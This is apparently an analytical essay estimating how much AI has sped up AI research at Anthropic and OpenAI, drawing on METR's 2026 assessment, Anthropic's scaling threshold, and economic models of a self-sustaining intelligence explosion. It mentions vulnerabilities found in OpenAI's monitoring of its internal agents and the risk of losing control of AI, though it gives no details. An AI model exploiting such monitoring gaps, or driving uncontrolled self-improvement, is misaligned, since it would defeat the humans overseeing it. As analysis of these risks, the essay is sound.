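AI that helps researchers mainly affects the part of effective compute that comes from better methods, the efficiency term. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year because training compute grew 2.5-fold and better methods multiplied that by four. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounted for 40% of the growth and methods for 60%.

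Progress that is twice as fast packs two of those years into one, so effective compute has to grow 100-fold a year. Training compute still grows only 2.5-fold. Methods therefore have to improve 40-fold a year instead of fourfold, which on the logarithmic scale is 2.7 times the old rate:

(2 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 2.7

Researchers find better methods by having ideas, writing code and running experiments, and the experiments need chips. Cotra uses a simple version of the Cobb–Douglas function that Kwa used, in which labour and experiment compute count equally:

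rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra thinks methods would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a compute share between a third and a half rather than exactly 40%. After allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, she puts the labour speed-up at a factor of 4 to 9.

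The general formula is

labour speed-up = ((P − s) / (1 − s))^(1/a)

where P is the progress speed-up, s is the share of earlier progress that came from training compute, and a is the weight of labour in finding better methods.

| P | s | a | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | 26 |
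| 1.4 | 40% | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The result depends most on the weight given to labour. If experiments are the main constraint and labour has a weight of only 0.3, researchers would have to work 26 times as fast to double progress, which is hard to believe of any company in 2026. The progress estimate also matters a great deal, because squaring it magnifies any error.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so further progress gets harder. In the past, hiring and extra chips made up for this. A laboratory that improves its methods 2.7 times as fast also uses up the easy improvements 2.7 times as fast, but it doesn't hire any faster, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If a year of progress at the old pace made further progress 1.5 times as hard, measured in labour, a speed-up from AI that started at 7 would have to reach 10 after six months and 14 after a year.

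Cotra's own guess for the present is about 10, which she calls very uncertain. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well, but the polls are poor confirmation of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

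Estimates that start from researchers and work forwards give much lower figures. With the same assumptions, the formula becomes

progress speed-up = 0.4 + 0.6 × √(labour speed-up)

Kwa's July estimate that labour had sped up 2.5 times implies that progress was only 1.35 times as fast. Todd did a similar calculation in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that researchers working 1.6 times as fast would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. He also reported Anthropic's view that even a fourfold labour speed-up would less than double the pace of progress. So either Anthropic's researchers became far faster between the summer and October, the pace of progress did not double, or something besides labour helped.

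### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. According to Brinsa, the company shared internal data on training and the benchmark results of unreleased models, and its researchers helped METR interpret them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, but METR had not asked to try the models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

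Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This omits "well-specified", which matters because models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR itself is uncertain how these scores relate to broader ability.

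The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines public benchmarks with the company's own. METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

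The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include in the fit. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing them with those companies' models could hide some of Anthropic's real progress. Which explanation is right matters a lot for the conversion, because a progress speed-up of 1.4 needs a labour speed-up of 2.8, close to Kwa's estimate, while 1.9 needs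 a little over 6.

### What Anthropic removed

METR listed the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

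The missing estimates of algorithmic progress are a particular loss because they measure how fast methods are improving. Readers could have used them to replace the assumed compute share of 40% with real data and check whether methods had sped up 2.7 times. Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, so outsiders have that number without the argument for it.

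Mowshowitz infers that METR could publish only part of its argument and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to weigh it. Someone who read the complete document might well estimate a range nearly as wide.

One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

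### Could the doubling be an artefact?

The ratio between two slopes depends on where one trend ends and the other begins. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes an example from April, Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3. At that stage, the later trend depended heavily on one very good model.

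By October METR had more models to work with, including some that Anthropic had never released. The additional models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably argue that Mythos Preview was one large step and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. He notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 once METR added the recent internal models.

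Mixing released and unreleased models can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose a laboratory gives its staff a new model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and releases each one publicly two months later. If a chart plots the older models by release date but the newest by the date staff first used it, the last gap shrinks from four months to two, and the pace of progress appears to double. METR could avoid this mistake because Anthropic told it when each model became available to most employees, which let it date released and unreleased models the same way.

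A slow reference period is harder to rule out. Anthropic may have made unusually little progress before late 2025, so part of the later rise could be the company catching up with its rivals. Todd raised this possibility in May, noting that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch AI's index. Such gains would be real, but they couldn't continue at the same rate once Anthropic had caught up.

Benchmark tuning could also raise the ratio, if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025 than before. A change in what the company trains for could have the same effect. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and programming tasks than Epoch AI's, which emphasises maths more at the top end. A laboratory that moved most of its RL to programming agents would gain points faster on such an index, even if its models were improving no faster overall. The benchmarks are also increasingly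 saturated, which makes the newest and most important scores the least certain.

These problems are good reasons to doubt that the figure is exactly 2, but they don't make a good case that nothing changed. METR's main analysis, its alternative analyses and its internal evidence all point towards some acceleration, though at the low end it would be small.

### Dividing the credit

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace and other causes added 0.2 times, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls the 80% figure a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

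The causes may also have changed over time. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but it considered AI "a key factor" in keeping the faster trends going. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration therefore depends on a judgement about what would have happened in 2026 without AI, which benchmark charts can't show.

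Reinforcement learning (RL) is an obvious possible explanation for the early part of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, with RL as his example, rather than from more research effort. But METR's reference period began in March 2024 and already included the first year of reasoning models. RL could explain the later acceleration only if it improved Anthropic's models even faster after October 2025 than it did when it was new and cheap to scale. That is possible, since Anthropic may have been slower than OpenAI to scale up RL, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

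In May, Todd thought the most plausible explanation for Mythos Preview was a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost users about five times as much, which suggested it was about five times larger. METR, which had internal figures on training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

**Staff.** One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Hiring is unlikely to explain most of a doubling, because the sevenfold increase in labour would have to come on top of Anthropic's existing workforce growth. It would also take more than seven times as many people, and about 50 times as many if a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Hiring could still account for part of the 20% that METR assigns to other causes.

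### The chips that run experiments

METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use many chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong reason to use more chips for this. When AI makes it easier to turn ideas into code, more ideas are waiting to be tested, so each additional chip becomes more valuable for research.

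The staff METR interviewed described something similar. According to Brinsa, one said that colleagues left some ideas untested when each took a day or two to code, but now try far more with AI's help. Running more experiments generally takes more compute, unless researchers make them smaller.

Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as effective and the company also uses four times as much experiment compute, software progress becomes four times as fast. The increase in labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the increase in compute alone 1.9 times.

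This could explain much of the gap between Kwa's estimate and METR's. The next table again uses equal weights and a training compute share of 40%, and leaves out diminishing returns.

| Labour speed-up | Progress speed-up if experiment compute stays on trend | Progress speed-up if experiment compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for the spring) | 1.15 | 1.3 |
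| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate in July) | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll in March) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 12 (Anthropic's staff polls in October) | 2.5 | 7.6 |

With enough extra chips, Kwa's estimate leads to a progress speed-up of 1.9, the same as METR's main result. The exact match is luck, because all the inputs are rough, but it shows that Anthropic could have nearly doubled its rate of progress even if its researchers' speed-up was far below tenfold. If staff worked 12 times as fast and had 12 times the experiment compute, as in the bottom row, METR should have found a much larger acceleration than it did.

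Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help, 36% to experiment compute and 20% to other causes. The first two figures come from splitting METR's 80% 55 to 45.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that additional compute always costs the same. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants more for experiments has to buy them or take them from training or paying customers. Tadepalli concedes this, but calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled for AI's share to return to 80%. He also thinks it implausible that Anthropic was just slow to reallocate its chips, since frontier laboratories monitor their compute allocation very closely.

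Spending data don't resolve the disagreement. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Steady growth would have contributed to progress in the reference period too, so it doesn't explain why the pace changed. The total also includes chips that serve customers, so outsiders can't tell from it whether compute for experiments grew faster after October 2025, which they would need to know. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how they allocate compute, which could help if the categories separate experiments from final training runs.

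Whether AI should get 44% or 80% of the credit also depends on what the calculation is for. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made the researchers faster, it makes sense to credit AI with the gains from both. Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted this way. The 44% figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to limit experiment compute, because it counts separately the gains from extra chips, which such a limit could affect.

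The disagreement also affects how much we can infer about bottlenecks from METR's result. Davidson assumes that only labour growth accelerated, so he concludes that progress doubled without hitting a compute bottleneck. That would rule out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. If Anthropic did supply the extra chips, its doubling is much weaker evidence against that view.

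### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own test for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The current policy covers both acceleration and full automation. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold, but the company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to being able to do so.

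The argument is about the other route, which has two main parts:

- **Pace.** Anthropic has to observe or expect twice as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make. It compares this with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- **Cause.** AI automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to additional staff or compute.

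Anthropic also requires that the trend, if it continued, would probably bring even greater acceleration (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It states that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

The cause requirement is fairly easy to meet. Even on Tadepalli's figures, AI's direct help is the largest single contribution, at 44%, which would probably count as substantial. The pace requirement is harder to meet, partly because METR used a different reference period from the policy's. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was 20% faster than its average between March 2024 and October 2025, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under the policy.

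Anthropic's public position changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its stock-market prospectus that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
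| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra writes that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not met it, but calls this assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

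The August statement was technically defensible but gave readers the wrong impression. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

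The announcement of 10 November doesn't prove Cotra right. She relied on METR's measurements of past progress, while Anthropic relied on a forecast, which its policy allows. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. Its forecast isn't independent evidence that progress has doubled, especially since the company removed its forecasts from METR's public assessment. A forecast is still a sensible basis for a safety decision, because benchmark scores, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, show faster research only after it has happened.

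Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans closer oversight, including keeping records of critical AI development and using AI to search for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

### How much of this applies to OpenAI

No outside group appears to have published a comparable assessment of OpenAI's pace. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies, instead of only individual models, for the risk of losing control of their AI. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how well the company monitored its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but they did not measure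 how fast OpenAI improves its models.

The same formula can be applied to OpenAI, though the inputs may differ. If AI makes OpenAI's researchers 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, the formula implies that progress is about 1.1 to 1.35 times as fast. If OpenAI also raised experiment compute by the same factor as researchers' speed, the range would be about 1.2 to 1.9. Both ranges are far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, and both describe conditions only up to the summer.

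METR's ratio of 1.9 and its 80% attribution apply only to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had different starting points, and Anthropic may have been catching up when it seemed to accelerate. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, so training compute may account for a different share of OpenAI's progress.

OpenAI's public models show no second bend on Epoch AI's index up to July 2026. This is weak evidence against an acceleration at OpenAI, because Anthropic's acceleration was clear only when its unreleased models were included. OpenAI's progress may also have sped up in a way that only its internal scores show, or OpenAI may have gained much less from AI than Anthropic has. To tell which, outsiders would need dated scores for OpenAI's unreleased models and figures for the compute it uses on experiments.

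## Asking whether the gains compound

The gains compound, as claim C requires, only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI could instead double a laboratory's pace of progress once and then leave it at that pace for years. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The phrase now usually means AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the research, even with no new chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion doesn't follow. Ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or the work might have to wait for something AI can't supply.

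### More researchers, harder problems

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a laboratory whose chips can at first run one AI researcher. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the laboratory's software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
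|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Problems get harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but there are only twice as many researchers to write them, so each doubling takes longer. In the explosion, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, so the researchers finish sooner each time. If that pattern never stopped, progress would become infinite after eight months. Real progress would slow at some point because a fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount of computation.

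Economists use a more general version, based on a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling R makes A grow twice as fast, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

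If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time only if the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is greater than 1.

If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, β is about 0.83. Each doubling of A then takes 2^0.83 = 1.78 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers share the work, so the doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long, or 11% less time.

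This result can reverse if experiment compute stays fixed. Cotra's square-root formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so doubling labour without adding chips multiplies effort by only 1.41. The next doubling of A then takes 1.78 ÷ 1.41 = 1.26 times as long.

If the first doubling takes four months, software that improves in the first way becomes 1,000 times as efficient after about two years. Software that improves in the second way takes almost 12 years to get there.

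More generally, progress accelerates when r multiplied by the weight of labour is greater than 1. The table shows how the time taken by each successive doubling changes when λ is 1 and experiment compute is fixed.

| Returns to research (r) | Labour is all that matters | Labour counts for half | Labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +35% | +90% | +114% |
| 1.2 | −11% | +26% | +41% |
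| 1.4 | −18% | +16% | +30% |
| 1.9 | −28% | +2% | +14% |
| 3 | −37% | −11% | 0% |

A lower λ makes these changes smaller. With λ at 0.5, r at 1.2 and no compute limit, each doubling takes 6% less time than the last, rather than 11% less. Nobody knows λ for automated researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests they might make software efficiency improve ten times as fast, twice as fast or only 20% faster, the last because people may already have been finding most of the practical gains. If the workforce is ten times as large in each case, λ would be 1, 0.3 or 0.08.

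Progress could still be fast for a while before it fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a laboratory where r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

Laboratories also keep buying chips. With r at 1.2 and labour counting for half, the growth rate of software efficiency would eventually settle at 1.5 times that of experiment compute. If experiment compute tripled every year, efficiency would grow about fivefold every year. That would be very fast, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, because the growth rate would stay the same.

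### Estimating the returns

Past data can give an estimate of r. If efficiency (A) has been growing at a steady rate, the growth in research effort (R) must have just offset the problems getting harder, and r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. For example, if research effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency doubled every 10 months, r would be 1.2.

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, collected estimates from several fields. Most come from work by Epoch AI.

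| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. The figure's 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which doesn't account for the chance that counting authors is a bad way to measure effort. The data also cover the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute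 needed to use one.

The figure of 4 is very rough. It comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these data leave out. Better training combines with better prompting and tools, which might double r, and new abilities might double it again. That gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the data come from decades in which computers kept getting faster, so they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with a fixed set of chips. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that AI had fully automated AI research, that hardware then stayed constant and that people didn't prevent it. I think the wide range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it also means that the data do little to show whether r is above or below 1.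 Each adjustment is a judgement, and any one of them is large enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

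The two ends of that range lead to quite different futures, though. If the formula's λ is 1 and software starts out improving threefold a year, then with an r of 1.9 the pace of improvement becomes ten times as fast after about 1.7 years, when the software is 130 times as efficient as at the start. With an r of 1.2, reaching that pace takes almost five years, and the software has to become a million times as efficient. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much on a fixed set of chips.

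Chan's co-authors include Eth, Davidson and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, so the paper isn't independent support for the views of any of them.

### Can researchers do without more chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, researchers and chips are useful only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and buses. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. The formula with square roots has a σ of 1.

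The table shows how research effort rises when a laboratory gets more labour but no more chips, if the two start out equally important.

| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 50.5 |

When σ is below 1, more labour helps at first and then almost stops helping. With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort.

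Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily one can substitute for the other. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their alternative model uses the same data but assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, and it puts σ, the elasticity of substitution, at about 0. Under that assumption, if a laboratory gets ten times as many chips but each useful experiment also needs ten times as many, it can run no more experiments than before.

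People who expect an explosion reply that experiments also need less compute as software improves. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failed runs early, and switch to improvements that need few chips, such as better prompting. But Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may learn little about a model many generations ahead from tests on a GPT-3-sized model.

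OpenAI's spending suggests that experiments are important. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only 10% of the company's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also explain that if a company divides its money sensibly, each input's weight is about equal to its share of research spending. In an older estimate, Epoch AI put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight is a third, r would have to be more than 3 for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. This share is a rough guide at best, and it would change as AI replaced salaries with computing bills.

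A laboratory could find out more easily by asking its managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much progress a team would make, compared with now, if it had twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If the answers were 1.1, 1.8 and 2 times as much, for instance, adding many AI researchers wouldn't achieve much without more compute.

### Methods that need large training runs

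Even if experiments take little compute, the best new methods may help only in large training runs. In one analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, methods improved pretraining efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency improved less than half as fast for small models.

An extreme version shows why this could stop an explosion:

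capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T, the training compute, is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. A laboratory with more compute than its methods can use, however, would get the full benefit of better methods for a while. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

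It also casts doubt on the estimates of r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from running a few such methods at ever larger scale, and that most software progress may come from better data. If so, researchers contributed less to past progress, and automating their work would achieve less than the historical trend implies.

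This seems to me the strongest technical objection, and Forethought accepts most of it. Its article *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) otherwise argues for an explosion, but concedes that software might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r and could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and every value in that lower range would mean a fizzle.

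### Waiting for training runs

Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI requires a run that long, the length of the runs limits the pace of progress, however many researchers there are.

A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the next run could take a third of the time and still have ten times the effective compute. Eth and Davidson show that the total time can then stay below a fixed limit, however many runs there are. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the limit is 20 months, because 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. With a first run of three months, the limits are 30 and 12 months.

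But any efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make models better. r has to be high enough to allow both, and Eth and Davidson accept that it might not be. They think the need for training would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it. In a simple model of Davidson's, the delay is up to three times the original length.

Labs can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that useful improvements don't always require a full training run, although the company hasn't said how it trained either model.

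### Running out of people to copy

Models have learned mostly from people, and Forethought considers two ways in which this could slow down an explosion.

The first problem is that training data gets harder to improve once it reaches the human level. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once a model is better than any banker, people can't supply better examples, so AI has to produce them by thinking for longer or by practising on problems with checkable answers.

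A "paradigm tax" could also slow progress. Models can work with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, partly because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be almost no such material about the new design. An AI that matches people at today's research might therefore do worse than them at research on the new design, until it writes its own training material or can learn from less.

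Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they would lengthen every step by the same proportion. If steps that would have taken 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months each took 50% longer, they would take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, so each would still be shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

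The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the handicap stays constant. If each new method is stranger than the last, or each improvement in data quality takes more thinking than the one before, the handicap grows and the steps could stop getting shorter. Past data can't easily rule this out, because nearly all of it comes from models that were still catching up with people.

### Tasks that only people can do

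The simple growth model also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that while people still do some of it, more efficient AI gives the laboratory more AI researchers for the same compute, whereas more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

If people still do a tenth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup in research to tenfold, however many copies of an AI are running. To keep accelerating, the laboratory would need models that can also do the remaining tasks, which are probably the judgement tasks models are worst at. The paper leaves out compute bottlenecks, so meeting its conditions wouldn't be enough for an explosion.

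### Tom Cunningham's calculation

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors make the best sceptical case. They ask how much a small gain in capability speeds up research, and whether that speedup is enough to keep AI improving itself without growth in staff or chips.

Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the result is more than 1:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

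They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency, staff numbers and chips have all grown about threefold a year. They base the last term on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models gain roughly 6.5 points when effective compute rises 2.7-fold (a factor that comes from using natural logarithms). The loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

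Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped engineers up at all. If Anthropic's staff were right in the spring of 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is well below 15%, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

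The true gain may be smaller still, since staff reported on their own work, not on research as a whole. If labour has half the weight in research effort, a fourfold labour speed-up only doubles that effort, and each point is worth about 4%. Even the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October would raise research effort 3.5-fold.

Other assumptions reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence includes a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is less than the 9% they measured. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%.

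In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume. If efficiency hasn't sped up to match, the returns to research are lower than 1. But OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so the effect on its total research effort could be minor.

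Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI's self-improvement loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it soon will be. Chan and colleagues, who are much more worried about an intelligence explosion, cite the same work and agree that AI hasn't reached that threshold. The two groups disagree mostly about how long the loop will keep getting stronger.

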